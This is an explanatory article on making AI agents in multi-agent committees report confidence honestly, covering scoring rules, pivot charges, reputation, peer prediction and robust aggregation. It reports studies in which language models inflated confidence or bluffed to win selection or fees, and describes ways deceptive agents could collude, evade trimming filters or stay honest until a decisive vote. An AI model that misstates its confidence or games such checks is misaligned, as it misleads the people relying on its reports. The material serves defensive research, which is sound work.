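A report of 0.9 earns 0.99 if the answer is right and 0.19 if it is wrong. For a member with a 0.6 chance of being right, that averages 0.67, while an honest report of 0.6 averages 0.76. For any belief q, the expected score is:

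1 − q(1 − q) − (r − q)²

Only the last term depends on the report, and it is zero when r equals q. Misstating a belief by d, in either direction, therefore lowers the reward by d² on average.

The squaring is essential because, if the reward fell in proportion to the error, the same member would average 0.6 by claiming certainty and only 0.52 by honestly reporting 0.6. Boutilier (2011), in *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts*, calls a scoring rule strictly proper if every dishonest report has a lower expected score than the honest one. The Brier score is strictly proper, and so is a score based on the logarithm of the probability that the member gave to the actual outcome. Both reward members for reporting what they believe, so an adviser who sincerely felt 99 per cent sure would still report 99 per cent.

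### When the report also wins something

In Boutilier's example, a mayor asks a weather forecaster how likely it is to rain. If the chance is high enough, the mayor will move a ceremony from the park to a banquet hall owned by a relative of the forecaster. The forecaster may exaggerate the risk of rain even if the mayor pays by a proper score.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, work out when such exaggeration pays. They consider a coordinator that receives contributions from several AI agents and uses only those with the highest reported confidence. Suppose an agent would miss out with an honest report of q but win a place with q + d. Let b be what the place is worth to the agent and β the weight of the Brier score in its payoff. Overstating gains b and costs βd² on average, so it pays whenever:

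b > βd²

With b = 0.05 and β = 1, an agent can gain by overstating its confidence by up to 0.22. For example, an agent with an honest confidence of 0.6 would gain by claiming 0.8 if that won it a place.

Giving the score more weight reduces overstatement only slowly. Stopping overstatements larger than 0.05 takes a weight of 20, and stopping those larger than 0.01 takes a weight of 500. No finite weight stops them all, because the penalty shrinks with the square of the overstatement while the gain from tipping the decision stays the same. The penalty is therefore smallest in close contests, where a small overstatement is enough for one member to tip the decision.

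The company's adviser needed to tell a larger lie. The evidence justified 60 per cent confidence, but the adviser had to report at least 96 per cent for supplier Y to win. Under a Brier score with a weight of 1, that lie would reduce the adviser's expected reward by 0.13, so a commission from Y worth more than that would have made it worthwhile.

### How language models responded to the prize

Zhou and colleagues tested whether language models inflate their confidence for this reason. Six agents, two each on Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-4B and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, competed for two places in each of 200 web searches. The researchers fixed each agent's findings and initial confidence, then explained the payoffs and asked for a final confidence figure. As a control, they asked each agent to restate its confidence without any payoff.

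When selection was the only reward, average confidence was 0.218 higher than in the control. Of the agents that would have missed the top two with their first figure, 95.8 per cent raised it enough to cross the cutoff. Adding a Brier score reduced the average increase to 0.070, but 51.6 per cent still crossed it.

This was a hard test for the Brier score because a place was worth 1 and the score also had a weight of 1, so any overstatement that won a place would have raised the agent's total payoff. Agents that held back from overstating gave up that gain. In a separate test with the same reward, a calculator showed the agents the expected payoff of every permitted report, and 75.3 per cent crossed the cutoff. The calculator probably made the inflation worse because inflating had the higher expected payoff.

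All six agents had the same incentive, so these figures measure how readily models inflate their confidence, not how often a single model tips the selection.

### Cancelling the prize

Boutilier proposes cancelling out whatever the expert gains from the decision. If the forecaster receives a favour worth 0.05 when the ceremony moves indoors, the mayor deducts 0.05 from the forecaster's pay in that case. The forecaster then has only the proper score to maximise, so an honest report is again the best one.

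Zhou and colleagues call this compensated proper scoring and add two payments to it. An agent that wins a place earns a credit if its contribution is right, but pays a "pivot charge" for the loss its presence causes the others. The coordinator calculates this charge as the best total the other agents could have achieved without the agent, minus the total they achieve with it. If there is only one place, the charge is the place's value multiplied by the highest losing report.

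For example, suppose three agents compete for one place whose value to the group is 1. Their honest confidences are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4. Winning the place is worth 0.05 to any of them, and the Brier score has a weight of 1. The agent at 0.7 is considering reporting 0.81, which would win it the place. The table shows its expected payoff.

| Reward | Reports 0.70 | Reports 0.81 | Gain from overstating |
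|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 0.790 | 0.828 | +0.038 |
| Brier score, prize cancelled | 0.790 | 0.778 | −0.012 |
| Prize cancelled, with credit and pivot charge | 0.790 | 0.678 | −0.112 |

In the last row, the agent expects a credit of 0.7 for the place but pays 0.8, the report of the agent it displaced. If everyone is honest, the agent at 0.8 wins, expects a credit of 0.8 and pays 0.7, for a net gain of 0.1. An auction in which the winner pays the highest losing bid works on the same principle.

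Cancelling the prize is enough to make honesty the best report, and adding the pivot charge increases the loss from misreporting. The charge makes the most difference in close contests. If the leading rival were at 0.71, a member who misreported just enough to overtake it would lose about 0.0001 with the prize cancelled and about 0.01 with the pivot charge as well.

The pivot charge cannot replace the proper score, because it is the same for all reports that lead to the same selection. In one of Zhou and colleagues' cases, an agent whose true confidence was 0.165 could have reported any value from 0.01 to 0.36 without losing anything.

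The coordinator can audit a random sample of answers and scale up the payments so that the average payment stays the same. If it checks one answer in ten, for example, it pays ten times as much after each audit. But the sample must include agents that did not win a place, and a company may never find out how reliable a supplier it didn't hire would have been.

### What cancelling the prize achieved

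In the tests with a calculator, both compensated schemes removed nearly all the inflation that mattered. "Audited pivot scoring" is Zhou and colleagues' full scheme.

| Reward | Losing agents that crossed the cutoff | Same agents in the same order as with honest reports |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score alone | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated proper scoring | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited pivot scoring | 0.8% | 85.5% |

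Compensated scoring, the simpler scheme, reproduced the honest selection more often, probably because agents could find its best report more easily. They chose a report with the highest expected payoff 94 per cent of the time under compensated scoring and 87 per cent under audited pivot scoring. Nobody tested either scheme on models without a calculator.

The pivot charge was more useful when agents could estimate their payoffs only roughly. In simulations where a program chose the reports from noisy estimates, 11.2 per cent of individual reports were far enough off to change the selection when the charge applied, compared with 18.6 per cent without it. When all six agents' reports were combined, the selection matched the one honest reports would have produced 59.7 per cent of the time with the charge and 41 per cent without it. Compensated scoring did as well only when its Brier score had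 about eight times the weight.

A coordinator also has to know what the prize is worth. If a place is worth 1 and the coordinator cancels only 0.95, the remaining prize is 0.05, as in the earlier example, and agents under compensated scoring would again gain by overstating by up to 0.22. With the pivot charge, the limit would be about 0.05 in a contest for one place of value 1. In the simulations, both schemes always reproduced the honest selection when the coordinator valued the prize correctly. A 5 per cent error cut this to about 15 per cent of cases under compensated scoring and 46.5 per cent under audited pivot scoring.

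Infrequent audits make payments erratic. Auditing one answer in ten, rather than all of them, multiplied the variance of the payments by 15 in the web searches and by 30 in a second task, diagnosing database faults. The coordinator audited nobody in more than half of all rounds. The guarantee of honesty assumes that agents care only about their average payoff, so it may not hold for an agent that avoids risk.

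Honest reports also led to better selections in the database task. Six specialist agents competed for two places, and a program chose the report that would earn each agent the highest reward. The coordinator's selection met the benchmark's success standard in 63 per cent of cases under the plain Brier score and 91 per cent under audited pivot scoring.

### Setting a higher bar

A coordinator that knows what the prize is worth but cannot cancel it can raise its bar to allow for the inflation. Lovén and Tarkoma (2026), in *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration*, study a coordinator that approves every agent whose report reaches a fixed bar. Suppose it wants to approve agents with at least a 0.4 chance of success, and b/β is 0.09. Agents will overstate by up to √0.09, or 0.3, to win approval, so the coordinator sets the bar at 0.7. An agent with a 0.41 chance gains by reporting 0.7, but one with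 a 0.39 chance would lose more from the score than approval is worth.

The coordinator approves the right agents, although every agent between 0.4 and 0.7 reports 0.7. These reports are good enough for a yes-or-no decision, but they would mislead a group that used them as weights, because an agent at 0.41 would count as much as one at 0.7.

Checking reports against outcomes exposes large inflation much sooner than small inflation. Lovén and Tarkoma show that the number of outcomes needed scales with the inverse square of the inflation, so detecting an overstatement of 0.03 takes about 100 times as many outcomes as detecting one of 0.3. The method also fails if the prize is too large. In this example, if b/β were above 0.36, an agent below 0.4 would gain even by claiming certainty, so no bar could keep it out.

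### Reputation as the only restraint

Someone who hires an AI agent may be unable to change its rewards, only to stop hiring it. Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026), in *The Confidence Game*, model this situation over two rounds. In each round, a user can do a task herself or pay the agent a fee to do it, whether or not it succeeds. Each task is either easy, with an 85 per cent chance that the agent succeeds, or hard, with a 15 per cent chance. Only the agent has this information, and it reports high or low confidence. With the values in their experiment, delegating is worthwhile for the user if the chance of success is above 60 per cent.

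The user doesn't know how able the agent is or whether it is honest, and revises her opinion after seeing the result. Complete honesty is not an equilibrium of this game. If she expected every report to be honest, she would attribute a failure after a high report to bad luck, and the agent could bluff on hard tasks without penalty.

Reputation restrains the agent if one failure would cost it the next job. Let δ be the weight that the agent gives to the first fee and 1 − δ the weight it gives to the second. Bluffing on a hard task wins the first fee but loses the second with probability 0.85, so the agent bluffs on every hard task if:

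δ > 0.85(1 − δ)

This is true when δ is above 0.46. An agent that cares more about the future bluffs on only some hard tasks. But if its reputation is strong enough to survive a failure, it bluffs on all of them, however much it values the next fee.

A user who doesn't delegate learns nothing about the agent, so the agent might report low confidence to avoid being tested. Arghal and colleagues show that this can happen in equilibrium only if the user thinks the agent is more likely to be strategic than honest.

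They put the language model gpt-oss-120b in the agent's position about 4,000 times and told it the true chance of success. It reported high confidence on 98 per cent of easy tasks and 56 per cent of hard ones. Where the theory predicted a bluff on every hard task, the model bluffed on 72 per cent of them. One reason was that it underestimated how readily the user would delegate.

The instructions called the model a "strategic" agent and told it to maximise its payoff. The experiment therefore shows what a model will do when told to pursue a fee, not how often it would inflate its confidence unprompted. The rate also varied with the wording, from 56 to 86 per cent across five versions of the instructions.

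The model also inflated its confidence on real mathematics questions, where it had to judge its own chances of being right. Outside the game, its average confidence was 82 per cent and its accuracy 73 per cent. Inside the game, this gap doubled to 19 percentage points. High confidence also became less informative. Answers given with at least 90 per cent confidence were right 87 per cent of the time outside the game and 74 per cent inside it.

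Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who trusted the reports in the main experiment would lose 68 per cent of what she could gain by delegating to an honest agent. If she knew exactly how the agent bluffed, she could recover less than a third of that loss, because she could discount every high report but could not tell which ones were bluffs.

### When nobody can check the answer

All these methods depend on outcomes that someone can eventually observe. Some questions have no such outcome, or the group may need to reward its members before the outcome is known. Peer prediction avoids this problem by scoring each member's report against other members' reports.

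One form of it, the Bayesian truth serum, asks each member for an answer and for a prediction of how the other members will answer. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, explain that it rewards answers that are "surprisingly common". The score for an answer is:

ln(actual share of members who give it / predicted share)

The predicted share is the geometric mean of the members' predictions. Suppose 40 per cent of a group choose Y when everyone predicted 25 per cent. Those who chose Y score ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, while those who chose X score ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. Y scores higher despite being the minority answer. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions.

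The scoring rewards honesty because members who believe Y have some evidence that others believe it too, so they expect Y to be more common than the group as a whole predicts. This reasoning requires members to share background assumptions and to expect honesty from one another. It also requires a large group, because in a committee of seven, each member's own answer makes up a seventh of the share that determines that answer's score.

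Mytsyk and colleagues used the score to train a language model, treating several of its responses to the same true-or-false question as the members of a group. Under pressure from a user, the model changed its answer 23 per cent of the time before training and 4 per cent afterwards. Its accuracy under pressure rose from 80 to 93 per cent. Two variants of the score intended for small groups did not reduce how often the model changed its answer.

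*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) rewards a member according to how much their answer helps a separate model predict another member's answer. If reading Ana's answer raises the probability that the model gives to Ben's from 0.2 to 0.5, Ana earns ln(0.5/0.2), or 0.92. Honest and informative answers should help most, because they reveal more about the facts that other members are also responding to.

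The predicting model can be much weaker than the models it scores. Qiu and colleagues started with an 8-billion-parameter model that malicious training had made less truthful. Retraining it on scores from a 0.135-billion-parameter model recovered most of the lost truthfulness. In other tests, a language model that judged answers directly did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Peer prediction still worked when the size difference was more than a hundredfold.

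Members who share a misconception can earn good scores by reporting it honestly, so agreement between members doesn't prove that they are right. If all members swap "true" and "false" in both their answers and their predictions, every score stays the same, so a truth serum can't detect the swap. Neither method directly checks the confidence figure that a quality-weighted committee would use as a weight.

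### Agents that rewards do not reach

A coordinator can cancel only the benefits it knows about. The banquet hall might secretly pay the forecaster, and an AI agent might earn fees for its developer that the coordinator never sees. Boutilier shows that the incentive to misreport is limited if the coordinator is nearly right about the expert's interests. But even a small error matters, because with a Brier score of weight 1, an uncancelled benefit of 0.01 makes an overstatement of up to 0.1 worthwhile.

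Members can also collude. In the three-agent example, the agent at 0.8 pays a charge of 0.7 because that is what its closest rival reports. By reporting 0.4 instead, the rival would lose 0.09 from its own score but save the winner 0.3, so the two could share a gain of 0.21 at the coordinator's expense. Copies of one model, or agents run by one company, might find this easy to arrange. Zhou and colleagues leave collusion to future work, along with agents that adapt the content of their answers to the reward.

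Rewards also have to influence the agent's behaviour. A language model has no use for money, so its operators must either tell it to maximise a payoff, as in these experiments, or use the score to train it. An outsider's agent may have had neither the instruction nor the training.

A hostile agent that responds to the payoff would lose some of it by lying. In the three-agent example, an agent that knew its answer was wrong would lower its payoff by about 1.46 on average under audited pivot scoring if it reported 0.81 instead of zero. An attacker who stood to gain more than that from a bad decision would still lie. A broken agent, or one ordered to report 1.0 every time, would do so whatever the payoff. Audits would eventually expose it, but if the coordinator checks one answer in ten, the first audit comes, on average, at the tenth decision.

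## Decision rules that limit or check what one member can do

When rewards don't influence a member, the group can change how much that member's report counts or check the answer before relying on it. The simplest rules don't require knowing who is reliable, but they limit a true expert's influence as much as a liar's.

### Caps and medians

A cap sets a maximum weight for any report. If the company had counted every figure above 80 per cent as 80, supplier X would have beaten supplier Y by 230 points to 215. Under log-odds weights, the same cap lets a member outvote at most three others who report 0.6, instead of 17. It also reduces the group size at which the expected honest margin matches the largest possible weight, from about 86 members to about 18 when members are right 60 per cent of the time.

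In the committee of five whose fifth member is either an expert or a liar, this cap gives 93 per cent accuracy with the expert and 13 per cent with the liar. A plain majority gives 80 and 48 per cent. A lower cap would move the results closer to the plain majority's.

A group that combines scores needs a different limit, such as taking the median. A trimmed mean, which drops a fixed number of the highest and lowest scores and averages the rest, is a milder limit. Both also discard valuable information that only one member has. If six judges rate a supplier 8 out of 10 and the seventh, who has seen its accounts, gives it 1, the median is still 8.

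Medians also protect against malfunctions. *RoPoLL* (Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky, 2026) studies panels of language models that score other models' answers on several attributes. When software can't read a judge's output, it records zeros. This happened with the smallest of the 13 judges on 33 per cent of one set of multilingual prompts. *RoPoLL* replaces the panel's average with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance from all the judges' sets of scores. With one attribute, this is the ordinary median. A minority of judges can't move it arbitrarily far, and unlike a trimmed mean, it doesn't require guessing how many judges are bad.

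When Acharya and colleagues corrupted scores in ways that looked plausible on each attribute separately, the geometric median did about 19 per cent better than averaging. It did up to 1,000 times better when they inserted values far outside the scoring scale, but rejecting such values would probably achieve much of that benefit. Averaging is better when errors are only random noise. For a large panel scoring one attribute with normally distributed errors, a median needs about 57 per cent more judges to be as precise as an average.

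### Trimming in a network

Members can trim extreme values without a central counter. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes a method called W-MSR (weighted mean-subsequence-reduced), in which each member discards neighbours' values that are extreme compared with its own and those of its other neighbours. To guard against up to F bad neighbours, the member removes up to F of the highest values above its own and up to F of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest with its own.

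On the panel of Ana, Ben and Cai, Ben would discard Cai's 10 for option A in every round. He and Ana would stay at 4 and the panel's mean would stay at 6, so option B would win with its 7. Ben would do the same if Cai's rating were the only correct one.

The filter can also prevent honest members from agreeing. Suppose seven honest members form a ring, where three adjacent members hold the value 4 and the other four hold 7, and each guards against one liar. A member at the boundary hears one value equal to its own and one different value, and discards the different one, so no member ever changes its value. *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control* (2022) gives a similar example of a network with no malicious members that never reaches agreement.

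Engineers use a property called r-robustness to rule this out. A network is r-robust if, for any two groups of members that don't overlap, at least one group has a member with at least r neighbours outside that group. W-MSR can discard up to 2F values, so if r is 2F + 1, that member still uses at least one value from outside. According to *A Survey of Resilient Coordination for Cyber-Physical Systems Against Malicious Attacks* (2024), this guarantees agreement, while an r of F + 1 is necessary but may not be enough. In a complete network, r can be as high as half the number of members, rounded up, so five members give an r of 3, which is enough to guard against one liar.

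*Competition-Based Resilience in Distributed Quadratic Optimization* (2022) points out that a designer must estimate the number of liars, that checking robustness in a large network takes too much computation, and that an existing network may have too few links. Friedkin-Johnsen updating, which keeps members attached to their first opinions, did better than W-MSR in a network where each member had only three neighbours and two members were malicious. Friedkin-Johnsen updating bounds the error but does not guarantee agreement.

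In *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, Anand and Pappas (2026) added a trimming filter to language-model agents. Fifteen honest agents had to agree on a whole number from 0 to 50 while other agents tried to split them by proposing very high or very low numbers. With two such agents, the honest ones agreed in three of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. The researchers had, however, set the filter to guard against six dishonest agents. Even with no dishonest agents, the filter raised the number of successful trials from six to ten.

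Any number counted as a success if all the honest agents chose it, so the experiment measured agreement, not accuracy. Anand and Pappas add that an adversary could evade the filter by proposing values within the range of the honest agents' values. Such an adversary can't move the outcome far when the honest values are close together, but it may still tip the decision when they are widely spread.

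### Weights from past accuracy

A group that eventually learns the right answers can base its weights on results instead of claims. One rule halves a member's weight after each error. If the others keep their weight, a member that starts with 17 times the normal weight is still slightly above normal after four errors and falls to about half the normal weight after five. If the others are wrong on two questions in five and lose weight as well, a member that is always wrong takes about seven questions to fall below them.

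The rule also limits how many mistakes the group can make. Whenever the group chooses the wrong one of two options, at least half of the total weight backed it, so halving those weights removes at least a quarter of the total. Suppose one of seven members is never wrong and keeps a weight of 1. If everyone starts at 1, the group can make at most six mistakes, because a seventh would bring the total below that member's weight. If one of the others is a liar who starts at 17, the limit rises to ten, whatever the liar does.

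But this limit counts all mistakes equally, and a liar can be honest until a vote that matters. The liar may even gain more weight by being honest than by making a false claim. Over 20 questions, a liar who is right 95 per cent of the time makes one error, while a typical member who is right 60 per cent of the time makes eight. If both start with equal weight and each error halves it, the liar ends with 128 times the weight of the typical member. A smaller penalty for each error, or a cap on the final weights, would reduce this advantage.

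In *Roundtable Policy*, Yao, Dong and colleagues (2025) keep a separate record of each member's performance in each subject, so that a model doesn't gain influence in biology by being good at mathematics. Language-model graders score each member's past answers from −100 to 100 and state how uncertain they are. Another model then reads the members' new answers alongside these records and writes the group's answer. On a set of science questions, the group's answers scored higher than those of every individual member in all nine categories except biology. The study did not include a dishonest member.

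Records can also be specific to a situation. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Remember and Reweight*, give each agent a memory of earlier debates. The agent retrieves debates that resemble the current one and checks how often a peer was right when it gave a similar response:

reliability = Σ(similarity × correctness) / Σ(similarity)

Correctness is 1 if the peer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Suppose a peer was right in one past debate, where its response had a similarity of 0.9 to its current response, and wrong in two others, where the similarities were 0.8 and 0.5. Its reliability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.8 + 0.5), or 0.41. The software labels a response "low confidence" if the peer's reliability is below 0.45 and "high confidence" if it is above 0.55.

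In groups of three copies of Qwen2.5-7B, the method averaged 60.7 per cent accuracy over four benchmarks, compared with 57.1 per cent for ordinary debate and 59.3 per cent for a vote among repeated answers from one agent. The gains over ordinary debate were larger when most agents started out wrong. On economics questions of this kind, accuracy rose from 18 to 29 per cent. On engineering questions of the same kind, correct agents switched to a wrong answer 26 per cent of the time with the reliability labels, compared with 41 per cent without them.

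All of these agents were honest, but a liar with a good record in similar debates would also earn the "high confidence" label. Jin and colleagues also warn that the memory stays fixed once the system is in use, so it may become less useful as the questions change. They add that a memory full of mistaken debates could reinforce errors.

### Letting the recipient judge the answer

In receiver-side evaluation, the recipient examines a member's current answer rather than its record of earlier ones. Lee and colleagues built Self-Anchored Consensus, their alternative to CP-WBFT, on this principle. It takes from W-MSR the idea of discarding up to F neighbours, but ranks them by how good the recipient judges their answers to be.

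Each agent first answers the question and scores its own answer from 0 to 1. In every round, it then:

1. sends its current answer to its neighbours;
2. scores each answer it receives, after trying to solve the problem independently;
3. finds the neighbours whose answers it scored below its own and discards the lowest-scoring ones, up to F of them;
4. reads the remaining answers with its own scores attached, and either revises its answer or keeps it.

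The agent scores each answer itself and ignores the sender's stated confidence. Because the score is its own judgement, it never discards an answer for scoring too high. It therefore drops at most F neighbours, instead of W-MSR's 2F, and the network needs only (F + 1)-robustness. That robustness keeps information flowing between groups but doesn't guarantee that the agents judge it correctly.

The table shows average accuracy before and after six rounds with one adversary in a complete network of seven agents, the conditions under which CP-WBFT collapsed. The researchers gave smaller models MATH-500, a larger set of mathematics problems.

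| Test | All seven agents | Four stronger agents | Two weaker agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, 30 questions | 69.5% → 69.5% | 83% → 82% | 77% → 80% |
| AIME 2025, 30 problems | 61.4% → 58.6% | 74% → 67% | 67% → 72% |
| MATH, 100 problems | 53.7% → 54.1% | 81% → 78% | 26% → 34% |
| MATH-500, 500 problems | 55.7% → 62.1% | 68% → 72% | 42% → 55% |

The protocol kept the adversary from doing much damage, but the committee clearly gained from discussion only on MATH-500. A plain majority vote on the first answers is a fairer comparison, and it would probably have been slightly more accurate on the commonsense questions. The committee was right 93 per cent of the time in the test with GPT-5.6-sol, where such a vote would always have been right.

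The protocol also needs many more model calls than a simple vote. Each agent makes one call for its first answer, then two in each round, one to score and one to revise, so n agents and T rounds take n(1 + 2T) calls. Seven agents and six rounds need 91 calls, compared with seven for a simple vote. Stopping early would reduce the number of calls but may lower accuracy. On the commonsense questions, the stronger agents' accuracy fell from 83 to 67 per cent after one round and returned to 83 only in the sixth, although with so few questions some of this change may be due to chance.

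Receiver-side evaluation fails when recipients can't tell good answers from bad ones. Suppose an agent that guards against one liar scores its own wrong answer 0.9, a neighbour's correct answer 0.2 and a liar's plausible mistake 0.7. It then discards the correct answer and keeps the lie. Lee and colleagues recognise that overconfident recipients can get stuck this way. They tested only an adversary that answered the wrong question, which should be much easier to spot than a careful lie.

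### Separate evaluators

A group can have some members answer and others judge the answers. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes DecentLLMs, a system in which worker agents answer independently and evaluator agents score each answer from 0 to 20 on five criteria, such as logical consistency. The system combines the evaluators' scores with a geometric median and selects the answer with the highest total. A worker's confidence therefore has no effect on the choice, and a dishonest evaluator supplies only one of several sets of scores.

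DecentLLMs answered 71 of 100 difficult multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 64 and 50 for two systems in which agents vote on a leader's answer. But Jo did not run those two systems and instead assumed that they would accept answers ranked about one-third and one-half of the way down the list. The comparison therefore mainly shows that the top-ranked answer was better than those below it.

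In a separate example that tested dishonest evaluators more directly, eight honest evaluators scored ten answers, one of them from a dishonest worker. Jo then added evaluators that gave this answer 100 and the rest zero. A correct answer still won with six dishonest evaluators but lost with seven. On the scores listed for this example, a plain average would have chosen a correct answer with up to five. Most of the protection came from the upper limit of 100 and from the honest evaluators, who had given the dishonest worker's answer only 23 points on average.

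The honest evaluators were less reliable when an answer was wrong but not obviously bad. One incorrect answer received a combined score of 83 while a correct one received 56. Some evaluators were also much more capable models than the workers, so asking one of them the original question might have worked as well.

### Removing the odd one out

Wolf and colleagues tried to protect their mixture of agents without knowing the right answers or which agent was deceptive. The table covers their worst case, in which one of the three arguments the final model read was deceptive. The four defences change what that model reads.

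| Defence | What the final model does | Calls to it | Accuracy | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reads all three arguments | 1 | 44% | – |
| Cluster & Prompt | Reads all three, with labels showing which are similar | 1 | 55% | 23% |
| Dropout & Vote | Answers once for each combination of arguments, then takes a majority vote | 7 | 61% | 35% |
| Dropout & Cluster | Does the same, then reads only the larger group of similar answers | 8 | 80% | 75% |
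| Cluster & Filter | Reads only the larger group of similar arguments | 1 | 82% | 79% |

The loss is measured from 92 per cent, the accuracy with no deceptive agent. Dropout & Vote is vulnerable here because three arguments can form seven combinations, and four of these include the deceiver's. If the final model gave the deceiver's answer in all four, the wrong answer would win by four votes to three.

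The two filters that remove a minority group did best. On the open-ended requests, both fully restored the committee's win rate. Cluster & Filter takes little compute because it only compares the texts and calls the final model once.

But the filter always splits the arguments into two groups, so with three arguments it removes one even when every agent is honest. *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) notes that an honest specialist may be an outlier because it saw information the others didn't. That could easily happen when agents read different parts of a passage. If only one agent has the page that answers the question, the filter may remove that agent's argument.

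### Matching the remedy to the decision

When an answer can be checked, the best remedy for misreporting is to check it. A group can test a program, verify a calculation or visit a building before buying it. Recipients or separate evaluators should then judge the work without seeing the author's confidence. Checking only the leading answer takes less work than having everyone score every answer, and it is enough to reject a bad choice, though not to find a better one.

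When a group can't check an answer in advance but learns the result later, past accuracy is a better basis for weights than confidence, provided the questions are similar and the same members stay long enough to build a record. The group can also reward members for reporting their confidence honestly. A cap on each member's weight is still useful, because a long record of small successes is weak evidence of how someone will behave when the stakes are high.

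A group that can neither check its members' reports nor consult their track records has no good way to distinguish an expert from a liar. A plain majority or a median is the safest choice, unless the group has strong reasons to trust its members. The group can still recover some of what a lone expert knows by treating an extreme report as a reason to investigate instead of giving it more weight. For example, a judge who gives 1 when everyone else gives 8 can't change the median, but can show the others the supplier's accounts. Cross-inhibition is an option for larger groups in which members copy one another, though it can help a lone zealot in a small group that starts out evenly divided.

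### When members make the same mistakes

These remedies rely on the other members being right often enough, and on their mistakes not all coinciding. Copies of one language model tend to make the same mistakes, and even different models do so to a surprising extent. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. At least one of 15 models was right on 98 per cent of questions, but their majority was right on only 84 per cent, compared with 91 per cent for the best single model.

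Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes such a panel is worth:

effective votes = n/(1 + (n − 1)φ)

Nine models from seven families judged whether one statement followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39, which made them worth about 2.2 independent votes. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. The panel was right 72 per cent of the time, about the same as its best member, whereas independent votes would have reached about 94 per cent. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong 9 per cent of the time.

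Kohli tried two methods: weighting the models by accuracy, and estimating each model's typical errors statistically. Across four sets of questions, they closed at most 11 per cent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and that of independent voters, even with access to the right answers. Copies of one model have similar records, so weights based on those records can't correct the errors the copies share.

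Similar models are usually more correlated. In *SynthAVE* (2026), the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. At those correlations, seven judges from one family would be worth 1.7 independent votes, and seven from different families 2.3. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a correlation of 0.36 to 0.39 between two judges that differed only in their training seed, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models. Diversity can still help, since the panel in *SynthAVE* did better than each of its 21 judges, although together they were worth only about 2.6 independent votes.

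When members share an error, each safeguard can work against the member who is right. If five of seven copies of a model make the same mistake, the median is their wrong answer, and an outlier filter removes the correct one. In Self-Anchored Consensus, a copy that has made the mistake is likely to give it a high score when another copy makes it too. Evaluators that run on the same model miss the same errors.

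A liar can choose a wrong answer that the model is already prone to give. If a committee has seven copies of the model, including the liar, and three honest copies make that mistake on their own, the wrong answer wins four to three. No cap on a member's voting weight can prevent this, because the liar needs only one ordinary vote.
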